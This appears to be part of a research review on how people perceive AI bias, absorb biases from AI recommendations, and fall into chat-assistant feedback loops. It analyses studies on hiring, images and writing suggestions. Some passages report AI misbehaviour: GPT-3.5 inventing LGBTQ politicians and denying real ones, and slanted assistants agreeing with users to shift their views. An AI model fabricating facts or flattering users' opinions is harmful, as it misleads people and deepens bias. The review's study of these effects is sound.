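Interviews can reveal problems that satisfaction scores miss. For *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), Gaba, Wall and colleagues interviewed 25 people who used ChatGPT at least once a week: nine non-binary or transgender people, eight women and eight men. Each interview, held in 2024, lasted about an hour. The researchers first asked participants about their own experiences, then showed them stories that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had written about a man, a woman, a non-binary person or "a person" doing something ordinary, such as buying a car.

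Twenty-three of the 25 users reported bias. One said that ChatGPT kept replacing their androgynous name with women's names. Another asked about chief executives and got answers that mentioned a "beautiful dress" for women and leadership for men. A third thought that ChatGPT's tone became passive-aggressive after the conversation revealed that they were non-binary.

The figure of 23 out of 25 doesn't show how common bias is. The interviewers asked people to recall biased answers, and people who agree to an hour-long interview about bias may be more interested in it than most users. Some examples were second-hand, from friends or Reddit, and some concerned other software, such as Google Translate.

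The stories provide firmer evidence because the researchers collected 40 for each description. Non-binary characters often struggled with people using the wrong pronouns, even in stories about college or work. Men tended to look for jobs and provide for their families, while one woman's car was "the key to her newfound independence". Stories about "a person" were more generic. Of these 40, 22 used "she" for the main character and 15 used "he".

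Participants disagreed about whether these stories were a problem. Several non-binary participants found the stories about non-binary people condescending, and one said they turned a person into "an object of struggle". Most of the men also thought those stories focused too much on identity, but two saw nothing wrong with them. The men generally liked the stories about women, but some of the women criticised them as stereotyped and emotional.

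One woman noticed that female characters moved towards independence, while male characters had it from the start. She could see this only because the interviewers showed all four versions of one story together.

Participants trusted ChatGPT less after the interview than before it. Trust fell most among those who had said they knew a moderate amount about AI bias, and hardly changed among those who had said they knew very little or a lot. Gaba and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether an hour of looking for bias made people more critical or whether participants gave the answers they thought the interviewers wanted.

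### Who notices bias?

People can look at biased training data without concluding that it will affect an AI system. For *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar ran three experiments with 769 people in total. They showed participants pictures that had supposedly taught a system to recognise emotions. In one version, the happy faces were White and the sad ones were Black, which could teach the system to treat race as a sign of mood. They then asked participants whether the system treated all racial groups equally.

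Most people reported no bias, according to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*. They were much more likely to report bias when they saw the system make more mistakes with Black faces than with White ones. In the third experiment, which included equal numbers of Black and White participants, Black participants were more likely to see bias, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black.

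The question tested both whether participants noticed the pattern in the pictures and whether they understood that software can learn from it. Someone who noticed that all the sad faces were Black but assumed that engineers had corrected for this would have seemed to miss the bias. The experiments therefore show that publishing training data is a poor way to warn the public, but they don't show that people fail to notice race in photographs.

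Users of chat assistants don't normally see the training data, so they have to judge bias from the answers. Participants in the experiments found a system's results the most persuasive evidence, but they saw its results for both Black and White faces, a comparison that a chat doesn't offer.

Personal experience can help people recognise bias. In *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024), Black participants recognised slights that other participants missed, such as a post asking why Black people like watermelon. People wrote these posts, but an assistant could produce a similar remark, and a developer's reviewers might well approve it if none of them belonged to the group it concerned.

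People's attitudes matter as well as their identity. Otterbacher, Checco and colleagues studied 280 people in Britain, the United States and India for *Investigating User Perception of Gender Bias in Image Search* (2018). Participants guessed what sets of nine pictures represented, then were shown the search terms and asked how objective the results were. They also filled in a questionnaire that measures hostile sexism, which is open antipathy towards women, and benevolent sexism, which is a positive but restrictive view of them, for example as naturally caring.

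Most participants rated the pictures as objective even when the gender imbalance was obvious. The pictures for "smart person" were mostly of men, but only 70 of the 280 participants did not rate them as objective. The number was 92 for "warm person", which produced mostly women, and 28 for "hot air balloon", which involved no gender bias.

People with more benevolent sexism were less likely to question the results for "smart person" and "warm person". For "smart person", each additional point on the sexism score roughly halved the odds of questioning the results. Participants who had correctly guessed the search term also tended to score higher on both kinds of sexism. This may be because someone who already associates men with intelligence sees a page of men, thinks of "smart" and regards the results as accurate.

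Otterbacher and colleagues conclude that sexist people are less likely to recognise gender bias in image search, but their evidence supports this for only some searches and one kind of sexism. Sexism made no measurable difference for "aggressive person" or "anxious person", and hostile sexism made none for any of the searches. The study tested two kinds of sexism on four biased searches, and the result for "warm person" wouldn't remain significant after correcting for the number of tests. The pattern is still plausible, and it fits the finding by Kay and colleagues that people rated stereotyped search results as better.

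### Suspecting bias and detecting it

In June 2026, The Harris Poll surveyed 2,131 American adults for Ruth AI, a company that sells AI career advice to women. Among those who had asked AI for career or pay advice, 43% thought their race, gender, ethnicity or sexual orientation had influenced the answer, according to HR Dive. Yet 76% of all respondents had never heard that researchers had found bias in such advice, as Allwork.Space's *New Harris Poll And Ruth AI Study* (2026) reports.

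The two percentages are compatible because one covers people who had asked for advice and the other covers everyone. People can also suspect bias without having read any research, for example because employers have treated them unfairly. They may also say "influenced" when they weren't harmed. For example, a woman who asked how to handle sexist colleagues might say that her gender influenced the advice and be glad that it did.

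The respondents had no way to check whether the advice they received was biased. Some may have been right, since researchers have found that models suggest lower salaries when the user is a woman. But others may have blamed bias for advice that anyone would have received, and some of the remaining 57% may have received biased advice without suspecting it. Ruth AI benefits commercially if women distrust general-purpose assistants, although The Harris Poll weighted the sample to represent the adult population.

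To measure whether users can detect bias, researchers would have to show them both biased and fair answers without saying which was which. If users suspect bias in 43% of the biased answers and 43% of the fair ones, they can't tell the difference. If they suspect it in 43% of the biased answers and only 5% of the fair ones, they miss more than half of the bias, but their suspicions are worth investigating. The survey reports only the overall rate of suspicion, so either case is possible.

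Knowing about bias may not change what people do, either. When told that AI can recommend lower salaries for women and people of colour, half of the survey's respondents said they were disappointed and a third said they were angry, but 16% didn't mind. Of all the adults surveyed, 47% would let AI negotiate their salary, and among men 53% would.

### What users find when they work together

People who can't judge an answer alone may be able to do so by comparing results with others. Hong Shen and colleagues (2021) called this everyday algorithm auditing. One of its best-known cases concerned the software Twitter used to crop large pictures for previews. Twitter had tested the software before releasing it and found no racial bias, but in September 2020 users noticed that the preview sometimes showed a White face and cut out a Black one. They began posting tall pictures with one face at each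 end, then swapped the positions, changed the clothes and shared the results.

Twitter users were right that the site's picture cropping was biased, but their most popular examples made the bias look bigger than it was. Twitter ran a larger test and found a 4% departure from equal treatment in favour of White people over Black people, and an 8% departure in favour of women over men. People tend to share the most striking pictures, so shared examples can reveal a bias but not how often it occurs. Twitter later stopped cropping most pictures this way.

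Chat assistants are harder to audit this way. Anyone could upload the same two faces to Twitter, but two people who ask an assistant the same question may get different answers by chance, or because its memory contains different facts about them. To compare answers, users would need to share their exact wording, repeat each question many times and record what was in the assistant's memory. They might also be unwilling to publish conversations about their health or salary.

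Gaba and colleagues propose that assistants let people flag and correct biased answers during a conversation, so that developers can look for patterns. Developers would still have to check the reports. Suppose 1% of answers are biased, and users flag 80% of those and 10% of the fair ones. Out of 10,000 answers, they would flag 80 biased ones and 990 fair ones, so only about 7% of the flags would be correct. The flags would be useful even so, because bias would be more than seven times as common among flagged answers as among all answers. Developers could run counterfactual audits on the flagged requests.

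The number of flags from each group would be a poor measure of how fairly the assistant treats that group. In Gaba and colleagues' study, the men complained less than the non-binary participants about some of the same stories, so groups that are treated equally could still send different numbers of flags. A group could also send few flags because its members have stopped using the assistant or because they accept the stereotype.

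## Do people take on the biases of the AI systems they use?

People often follow biased recommendations from AI systems, even when they judge fairly without them. In some experiments, they also learned a system's bias and showed it when they answered without the system. The evidence that people follow biased recommendations covers race and gender, but most of the evidence that they learn the bias comes from tasks such as judging the mood of faces or the colour of cells.

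People can follow an AI's biased recommendations without adopting its bias. A manager who interviews the applicants an AI recommends may think no differently of any group afterwards, and might choose other people without the system. But if the manager has come to expect White men to do the job better, that bias will carry over into decisions that involve no AI. Applicants can lose jobs either way. To distinguish the two effects, researchers have to look at judgements people make before they see the AI's advice or after it has stopped.

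### Hiring with biased recommendations

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether biased recommendations change whom people pick for a job interview. In the study, 528 people in the United States chose applicants for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to construction manager. In each round, they had four minutes to pick three of five men. Names and club memberships suggested that two of the men were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who left him out had to pick two men from one racial group and one from the other.

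Participants believed the recommendations came from an AI system, but the researchers had set them. For the moderate levels of bias, they used the rates at which three real language models preferred White applicants when ranking résumés, or reversed those rates. The table shows the results for high-status jobs.

| Recommendations | Share that favoured White applicants | Estimated chance that participants picked more White applicants |
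|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against White applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against White applicants | 0% | 9% |

Without AI, participants showed no clear racial preference, so the recommendations created a bias, in whichever direction they leaned, instead of strengthening one that was already visible. At moderate levels of bias, participants' choices matched the recommendations almost exactly. A slightly biased system, such as one that favoured White applicants 52% of the time, would therefore probably move people's choices by about two percentage points. The 90% figure shows the effect an extreme system could have.

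Earlier raters had scored the four qualified men's résumés about equally, so a recommendation worked as a tie-breaker, and the employer could follow it without choosing a weaker applicant. People might resist more if an AI recommended a visibly weaker applicant, but the experiment didn't test this because the AI never recommended the unqualified man.

A low opinion of the recommendations did little to reduce their influence. Among participants who rated them as poor, severe bias against White applicants still lowered the chance of favouring them for high-status jobs by about 45 percentage points. Participants who said the recommendations weren't important to them changed their choices by only 4 points on average when a severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when it went against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people resist the most obvious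 biases more easily. This part of the analysis was exploratory and needs replicating.

The experiment measured only whether people followed recommendations. The round without AI always came first, so nobody can tell whether participants would have kept favouring the same group once the recommendations stopped. A final round without AI would have tested this.

### Stereotyped first impressions

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on gender stereotypes with 782 people. Participants looked at photographs of young White women and men and chose the character traits that best fitted their first impression of each person. Earlier raters had scored every trait for how strongly people associate it with women or men. Participants judged 24 faces alone, then 24 new faces with recommendations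 that they believed came from an AI.

Without recommendations, participants showed some stereotyping, choosing more male-typed traits for men than for women. In the first two experiments, the recommendations were two highlighted traits out of six. Participants' bias grew when these always matched the stereotype and reversed when they always went against it, with participants then choosing more male-typed traits for women than for men. In the second experiment, with 191 people, the two groups differed by 2.59 standard deviations, a very large effect.

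Stereotyped recommendations and those that challenged stereotypes may have influenced participants equally in the second experiment, although the stereotyped ones seemed to have more influence. Participants' choices showed 46% of the bias in the stereotyped recommendations, but only 29% of the opposite bias in the challenging ones. These percentages don't account for any bias participants had before they saw the recommendations. If the recommendations had a bias of 100 in either direction and participants started with a stereotyped bias of 8.5, stereotyped recommendations would move them up to 46 and challenging ones down to −29, a shift of 37.5 either way.

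Resistance also depended on the gender of the face. Participants accepted male-typed traits for women as readily as female-typed ones, but were less willing to accept female-typed traits for men. Allan and colleagues think this may be because equality campaigners have spent decades challenging stereotypes of women and have focused less on stereotypes of men.

In the last two experiments, GPT-3.5 turned three traits into a description of about 30 words. These descriptions had similar effects, and about half of the stereotyped bias appeared in participants' choices. The descriptions that challenged stereotypes worked better than highlighted traits had, which suggests that people accept an unexpected judgement more readily when it is written as a full sentence.

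The researchers conclude that GPT-3.5's output amplifies human bias unless there are safeguards. However, they had supplied the stereotyped traits, so the experiments show how people respond to stereotyped descriptions, not how often GPT-3.5 writes them. The advice also stayed on the screen while participants chose. A photograph gives almost no information about a stranger's character, so participants may have followed the advice without believing anything new about women or men.

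### Pictures of financial managers

An experiment with AI-generated pictures comes closer to measuring a change in what people expect. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked Stable Diffusion, an image generator, for photographs of a financial manager. White men appeared in 85% of the pictures, though men of all races hold 44.3% of these jobs in the United States.

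The experiment had 100 participants. In each of 100 trials, they saw six faces, a woman and a man from each of three racial groups (White, Asian and Black), and picked the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. One group then looked at the generated pictures, three at a time for a second and a half, while a control group looked at abstract patterns. Afterward, everyone repeated the task.

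After seeing the generated pictures, participants chose the White man 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. In the control group, the figure fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The pictures added about 7 percentage points, or 0.46 standard deviations, though the uncertainty range is about 1 to 13 points.

Unlike the recommendations in the hiring experiment, the pictures didn't tell participants which face to choose. The researchers also used the generator as the public would, without adding any bias. This makes the result some of the best evidence that an AI system's social bias can affect people's own judgements. It also fits the results of the image-search experiments.

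But participants answered the same question immediately before and after the pictures, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. The question was also about who is likely to have the job, not who would be good at it. Someone could come to expect more financial managers to be White men and still hire fairly.

### How a small bias can grow

Glickman and Sharot studied how bias grows, using a simpler task unrelated to social groups. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but participants answered "sad" 53% of the time. Most of this small bias came from their early answers.

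The researchers then used these 5,000 answers to train a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. On new sets of faces, the network answered "sad" 65% of the time. The same network was 96% accurate and almost unbiased when trained on the correct answers, so its design didn't cause the bias.

The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were so inconsistent. If a program can't find a reliable pattern, it can still score well by giving the most common answer. In an extreme test, the researchers replaced the participants' answers with random ones, of which 53% were "sad". The network then labelled every set "sad". This was its best strategy because it would be right 53% of the time, compared with 50% if it split its answers equally. Language models can exaggerate a gender imbalance in much the same way.

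A new group of 50 people first judged 150 sets of faces alone and showed no bias. They then judged 300 more. Each time they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could change theirs. The first answer is the important measure because they gave it before seeing the network's answer for that set. The share of first answers that were "sad" rose from 51% at the start of this stage to 61% by the end. On average, it was 6.4 percentage points higher than when they judged alone, or 0.84 standard deviations.

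The bias had therefore grown from 3 points in the first group to about 6 points in people who learned from the network, and 11 points by the end. The researchers didn't train a second network on the new answers, so the experiment shows only one cycle of a feedback loop and can't show whether the bias would have kept growing.

They also ran the experiment with people in place of the network. These people studied the first group's answers and then judged new sets, calling 55% of them sad. Another 50 participants who saw this second group's answers developed no clear bias.

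The network might have had more influence because its answers were more biased or because people trusted an AI more. To separate these explanations, the researchers misled two more groups about the source of the answers. They told one group that the network's answers came from a person, and the other that people's answers came from an AI.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Rise in "sad" first answers, in percentage points | Changed their answer when the other disagreed |
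|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 6.4 | 33% |
| Network | Another person | 3.9 | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 | 32% |
| People | Another person | 0.9 (could be chance) | 11% |

The table shows why following advice and learning from it need separate measures. Participants who thought they were dealing with an AI changed their answers in about a third of disagreements, whatever the real source of the advice. But their own first answers shifted more than twice as much when the advice came from the network. Believing that advice comes from an AI makes people more willing to follow it, while what they learn also depends heavily on how consistently biased the advice is.

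A second task ruled out simple copying. Participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right, then decided how much weight to give an AI's estimate before seeing it. One version of the AI overestimated by about 25 percentage points. Among 120 people who used three different systems for 30 trials each, this version raised their average overestimate from 0.6 points to 2.7 (0.28 standard deviations). Another 50 people used only the biased system, for five rounds, and their bias reached 5 points. Longer exposure therefore had a larger effect, although people took on only about a fifth of the system's bias.

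The tasks with faces and dots don't involve prejudice, and people have few long-held opinions about either. Stereotypes may be harder to shift because people have formed them over years of experience. On the other hand, a claim that women are less decisive is much harder to check than a count of dots.

### Errors that remain when the AI is gone

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested whether people kept an AI's bias after they stopped using it. Participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue. For half of them, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the other half the rule was reversed. The supposed AI labelled 50 of 60 samples correctly, but it was wrong about all ten samples that were 40% dark and 60% light.

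In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who had the AI misjudged an average of 2.2 of these ten samples, compared with 0.7 for those who didn't. The difference was 0.59 standard deviations, even though participants knew the rule and could see the cells.

In the second experiment, 199 participants went on to judge 25 more samples without any help. People who had used the AI misjudged 35% of the critical samples while it was on and 18% after it was turned off. For those who had never used it, the figures were 6% and 5%, so nearly half of the extra errors remained. When samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, participants who had used the AI also classified them in the direction of its mistakes more often than the others did, by 0.37 standard deviations. They had received no advice on such samples, so they seem to have extended the bias to new cases.

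The errors persisted even more strongly in a third experiment, with 197 people. Those who started with the AI misjudged 37% of the critical samples with it and 33% afterwards without it. Others did the task alone first and had an error rate of 7%, but this practice didn't stop the rate from rising to 37% when they got the AI.

Participants may have learned a new rule from the AI, or they may have stopped looking closely and needed time to resume. The results for evenly divided samples fit the first explanation better, because looking closely can't settle which category such a sample belongs to.

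The paper says that biased recommendations can influence behaviour "in the long term", but participants moved straight from one part of the experiment to the next. Glickman and Sharot also acknowledge that they don't know how long their effects last. Guilbeault and colleagues' image-search experiment followed people for only three days. An experiment on social bias that brought people back after weeks of using an AI system would be more informative than another single-session experiment.

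Some evidence suggests that professionals are susceptible too. Vicente and Matute cite work by Adam and colleagues in which biased recommendations strongly influenced how both experts and non-experts responded to mental health emergencies. Without the recommendations, their decisions showed no bias. A later paper by Vicente and Matute describes a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. A case study can't rule out other causes, but this one took place in real medical work, where habits have more time to form.

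### Suggestions while people write

People may adopt a system's habits even when it offers no judgement. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o in grey whenever they paused and could accept them with a single key.

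The AI suggestions made Indian participants write more like Americans, changing both what they wrote about, including their choice of food, and how they described it. Indians who used the suggestions tended to describe their own food and festivals as an outsider might, with less cultural detail. The suggestions also saved Americans more effort than they saved Indians.

The researchers didn't plant this bias, so the result is more relevant to everyday products than results from systems built to be biased. But the groups were small, with only 24 Indians writing without AI. Participants also wrote with the suggestions in front of them, and someone who accepts a bland sentence about Diwali to finish sooner hasn't necessarily changed how they see the festival. Researchers could test for a change in view by asking the same people to write about another festival later, without suggestions.

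Other research indicates that writing suggestions can affect opinions as well as style. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which participants wrote with help from a language model that favoured one side of an issue, and their own views moved towards that side.

Conversation can have a similar effect. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), people who used a chatbot with a political slant moved towards its position, even when it conflicted with their own party's. Those who knew more about AI tended to move less, but this relationship was weak. These experiments show that a system can change what people think while appearing only to help with a task, but they don't show that an assistant's stereotypes would spread as easily, because stereotypes differ from political opinions.

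### What reduced the effect?

An accurate system can improve people's judgement through the same process by which a biased one harms it. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with moving dots, people who used an accurate AI reduced their own average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, an improvement of 0.32 standard deviations. In a separate group of 50 people who used only the accurate system for five rounds, the average error fell by 3.6 points.

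Participants thought the accurate system had influenced them more than the biased one, but the researchers measured equal influence from both. People who underestimate how much a biased system affects them have little reason to guard against it. Removing the bias from the system doesn't require users to notice it.

An unbiased system also has to offer advice that people will use. In one of Allan and colleagues' experiments, participants stopped stereotyping while they were using descriptions based on gender-neutral traits. When the researchers let GPT-3.5 word these descriptions more freely, participants chose the neutral traits less often and still stereotyped.

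The evidence that training users helps is weaker. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test about race and status before choosing applicants. Many employers use such tests to make staff aware of unconscious bias. They report that taking the test first increased how often participants chose applicants who went against the stereotype, by up to 13 percentage points. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant after correction, so employers can't count on an improvement of that size.

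Warnings are cheaper and easier to add to a product. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested several warnings in the tissue task in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*. In the first experiment, with 175 students, they told some participants that the AI was right 80% of the time and others that it was wrong 20% of the time. In the next two, with 198 and 243 people, they used a general statement that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often participants misjudged the samples on which the AI was always wrong.

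| Experiment and information given | Errors while the AI was on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no information | 29% | 19% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 2: general warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: never used the AI | 4% | 6% |

The warnings' effects were always in the intended direction, but the strength of the evidence varies. In the first experiment, the difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" could be due to chance, so it doesn't establish that stressing errors works better than stressing accuracy. The general warning clearly helped in the second experiment. In the third, people with and without the warning didn't differ significantly, and while the AI was on, both groups made many more errors than people working alone.

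The paper nevertheless concludes from its third experiment that the warning helped after the AI was turned off. At that point, the unwarned group made significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI, and the warned group didn't. But this doesn't prove that the warning made a difference, because two similar groups can fall on either side of the significance threshold when each is compared with a third. Comparing the unwarned and warned groups directly gives 24% against 15%, a gap that could be due to chance.

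A general warning that an AI can make mistakes also doesn't tell users which answers to check, and that is what they most need to know. In the third experiment, most participants without a warning noticed that the AI made mistakes. They estimated its error rate at 19% on average, close to the true 17%, but many still followed it on the samples it always got wrong. An assistant with a social bias could pose the same problem if it gave good advice to most people and consistently poor advice about one group, since its overall accuracy would still look reassuring.

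More specific warnings might help, but they would have to be accurate. Vicente and Matute cite research in which people trusted a fair model less after reading that it might be biased. A warning on every answer could therefore lead users to ignore good advice, including advice that would have corrected their own biases.

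## Does the feedback loop studied in search engines carry over to conversation?

Part of the loop carries over. In experiments, people asked a chat assistant more one-sided questions than they typed into a search engine, and their questions were most one-sided when the assistant agreed with them. It is much less certain that users' biases then pass into later versions of an assistant. Researchers have simulated that step and argued that it happens, but outsiders can't observe it directly.

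| Link in the loop | Search engine | Chat assistant | Main evidence for chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user sends | A few keywords | Full sentences, which often reveal an opinion | Experiments |
| What the user gets | A ranked list of pages | One composed answer | Experiments |
| What the user does next | Chooses which pages to open | Asks a follow-up question, rates the answer or stops | Experiments |
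| How this affects later answers to everyone | Clicks and links can change the ranking | Ratings and chats can enter training | Argument |
| How output affects later systems | New web pages enter the index | AI-written text enters the training data | Simulation and argument |

### One answer instead of a list

A page of search results shows several sources, so a user can see where they disagree. A chat assistant usually combines its material into one answer. This could reduce bias, because users can't skip the pages they dislike. It could also hide a mistake, because users don't see other sources that might contradict it.

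For *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues had 90 Americans choose between pairs of cars in spring 2023 by comparing cargo space and length. Participants used either a search engine or a tool based on GPT-3.5. The GPT-3.5 users took about 1.6 minutes per choice, against 3.4 for the search users, and did equally well on four ordinary comparisons. On a fifth, which the researchers picked because GPT-3.5 tended to get it wrong, 93% of the search users chose correctly, but only 47% of the GPT-3.5 users did. Of the 51 people with GPT-3.5, 23 asked a single question, got a wrong answer and chose the wrong car. The two groups nevertheless rated their tools as equally reliable.

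A second experiment, with 120 people and the older GPT-3, tested a warning more specific than a general reminder that AI makes mistakes. The tool marked figures in red when the model had given them a low probability. On the hardest comparison, 53% of people who saw these marks chose correctly, compared with 26% of those who saw plain text. When the tool also marked the likelier figures in green, 58% chose correctly. This approach may not work for stereotypes, because a model can give a high probability to a nurse being a woman.

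### False answers about LGBTQ politicians

In *The Chat-Chamber Effect*, Jacob, Kerrigan and Bastos (2025) compared chat with search by asking 50 people in India and 64 postgraduate students in Ireland to find out which openly LGBTQ politicians their country had elected, and when. About half used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 and the rest used Google.

| Correct answers | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
| India, three questions | 15 of 75 (20%) | 70 of 75 (93%) |
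| Ireland, four questions | 10 of 136 (7%) | 61 of 120 (51%) |

In some of the Irish failures, ChatGPT misled nobody because it gave no names and told users to consult official websites. The Indian errors were worse. Asked about members of state legislatures, ChatGPT gave 22 wrong answers out of 25. In 16 of them, it said India had never elected an openly LGBTQ member, which left out Shabnam Mausi Bano, a transgender politician who held a seat from 1998 to 2003. In the other six, it made up names.

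The researchers interviewed 23 participants within a week or so. Only 2 of the 11 who used ChatGPT had checked its answers, compared with 10 of the 12 who used Google. The comparison somewhat overstates how careful the Google users were, since opening several pages is a normal part of searching. But several ChatGPT users said they saw no need to check because the answers were specific, detailed and convincing.

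One interviewee believed ChatGPT's false claim that a politician was gay. The interviewee supplied a stereotype to make sense of it, pointing out that the man had long hair, no beard and trouble in his marriage.

Jacob and colleagues conclude that chat assistants can give people false information that suits their existing beliefs, and that people then accept it unchecked. The study gives better evidence that people accept the information unchecked than that it suits their existing beliefs. The paper doesn't report measuring participants' beliefs before the task, and someone who says afterwards that an answer fitted their views may have changed those views to match the answer. The researchers also didn't collect the prompts, so they can't tell whether participants' wording influenced ChatGPT's answers. Most of the errors about India's state legislators don't fit the theory well either. The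 interviewees leaned liberal, and several expected to find growing acceptance of LGBTQ people, yet ChatGPT usually told users that there were no LGBTQ state legislators.

### Questions that reveal an opinion

*Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) tested whether chat increases selective exposure by randomly assigning 115 Americans to a conventional search engine, a chat assistant based on a 2023 version of GPT-4, or the same assistant with links to its sources. Each participant researched one of three questions: whether the government should provide universal health care, whether sanctuary cities (which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement) should get federal money, or whether to cancel student debt. For each question, all three tools drew on the same 47 documents (18 in favour, 20 against and 9 neutral).

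Participants made at least three searches and wrote a short essay. They then rated two new articles, one that agreed with their original opinion and one that opposed it. Researchers who didn't know which tool a participant had used classified every query and essay sentence. In the table, a net share is the percentage that favoured the participant's own side minus the percentage that favoured the other.

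| | Search engine | Chat | Chat with links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net share of queries for own side | 1.5% | 15.0% | 16.2% |
| Shift in attitude towards own side (six-point scale) | 0.03 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Net share of essay sentences for own side | 35.4% | 34.8% | 34.8% |
| Agreement with the like-minded article minus agreement with the opposing one (five-point scale) | 0.80 | 1.79 | 1.89 |

Chat users made about 3.5 queries each, so a net share of 15% is roughly one extra one-sided question for every two people. One participant told the assistant that American college was overpriced and greedy, then asked whether that wasn't the real issue. People seldom type questions like this into a search box. Such a question includes the user's opinion, so the system can adapt its answer to it.

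The gap in agreement between the two articles more than doubled with chat, although attitudes and essays hardly differed. Perhaps people became more dismissive of the other side without moving further towards their own. The agreement result remains significant after correcting for six outcomes, but the query result would narrowly miss significance under a strict correction.

Links to sources made no measurable difference, probably because participants opened an average of only 0.43 per session. Search users also showed selective exposure, opening an average of 4.5 articles that agreed with their views and 3.3 that didn't. Comparing queries alone exaggerates the difference between the tools, because search users were selective in what they clicked and chat users in what they asked.

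The second experiment compared assistants that took the user's side, stayed neutral or took the opposite side. Sharma and colleagues gave each slanted version documents and instructions that favored its side. The three groups total 223 people, although the paper's introduction gives 213.

| | Assistant agreed | Neutral | Assistant disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net share of queries for own side | 42.9% | 15.6% | 12.3% |
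| Shift in attitude towards own side | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Net share of essay sentences for own side | 51.7% | 34.8% | 15.6% |
| Difference in agreement between the articles | 2.44 | 1.84 | 1.51 |

The researchers randomly assigned new participants to the two slanted assistants, but the 75 people in the neutral group were the chat users from the first experiment, so the safest comparison is between the two slanted groups. Participants asked far more one-sided questions when the assistant agreed with them. This is a small feedback loop within a single conversation, in which the user reveals an opinion, the assistant supports it, and the user asks for more of the same. Image-search experiments had tested only whether slanted results changed people's beliefs and choices, not whether they changed what people searched for next. But Sharma and colleagues report totals for whole sessions of three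 or four questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the slant grew from one question to the next.

People whose assistant disagreed with them noticed its bias. Those whose assistant agreed with them rated it only slightly more biased than the neutral one, and that difference could be due to chance. The disagreeing assistant didn't lead people to ask more balanced questions than the neutral one did, but it may have made their essays more balanced.

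All three topics were policies, on which people know their own position and know that others disagree. Some prejudice is like that, and a user who openly dislikes immigrants might well ask one-sided questions about them. But many stereotypes appear when the user isn't trying to confirm anything, as when someone asks for a story about an engineer and the model makes the engineer a man by default. For these stereotypes, selective exposure probably matters less than the model's defaults.

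### Narrow questions and broader answers

People can also ask one-sided questions without meaning to. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one, 768 people wrote search terms for subjects such as caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy. Depending on the subject, between 9% and 34% of the terms favored one side, and which side they favored correlated only weakly with the writer's beliefs (0.13 to 0.24). In the studies that asked about motives, at most 11% of people said they had been looking for confirmation.

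The researchers then randomly assigned people to opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad", and measured their beliefs after they saw the results. The table gives the difference between the two groups in standard deviations.

| Topic | Google | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Future gas prices | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Future crime rates | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 1.39 | 0.50 |

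ChatGPT's answers acknowledged the opposing view but still shifted people's beliefs in the direction of the query. On nuclear energy, its answers divided people much less than Google's results did, which suggests that a written answer can weaken the effect of a one-sided question. On crime rates, its effect was larger than Google's. The Google and ChatGPT results come from separate studies, so they don't establish which tool is worse.

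One-sided search terms explain only a little of why people keep their beliefs. In a Google experiment with 751 people, a one-point difference in beliefs about caffeine before searching predicted a 0.64-point difference afterwards when people used their own search terms. When everyone used the same balanced term, the predicted difference was 0.55 points.

In the experiment whose topic was closest to a social stereotype, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. Without their knowledge, half got answers from a version of ChatGPT instructed to be as relevant and accurate as possible, and half from a version instructed to be balanced and cover several perspectives. The broader answers left people with a more favourable view of ageing, by about 0.39 standard deviations as estimated from the reported test statistic. People rated both kinds of answer as equally useful and relevant,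 so a developer could broaden answers without annoying users.

However, a more favourable view isn't necessarily more accurate. A balanced answer suits a question on which the evidence is mixed, such as how ageing affects ability, since some abilities decline earlier than others. It would be a poor answer to whether some ethnic group is naturally dishonest, because giving both sides equal space would make a prejudice look respectable.

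### Assistants that search the web

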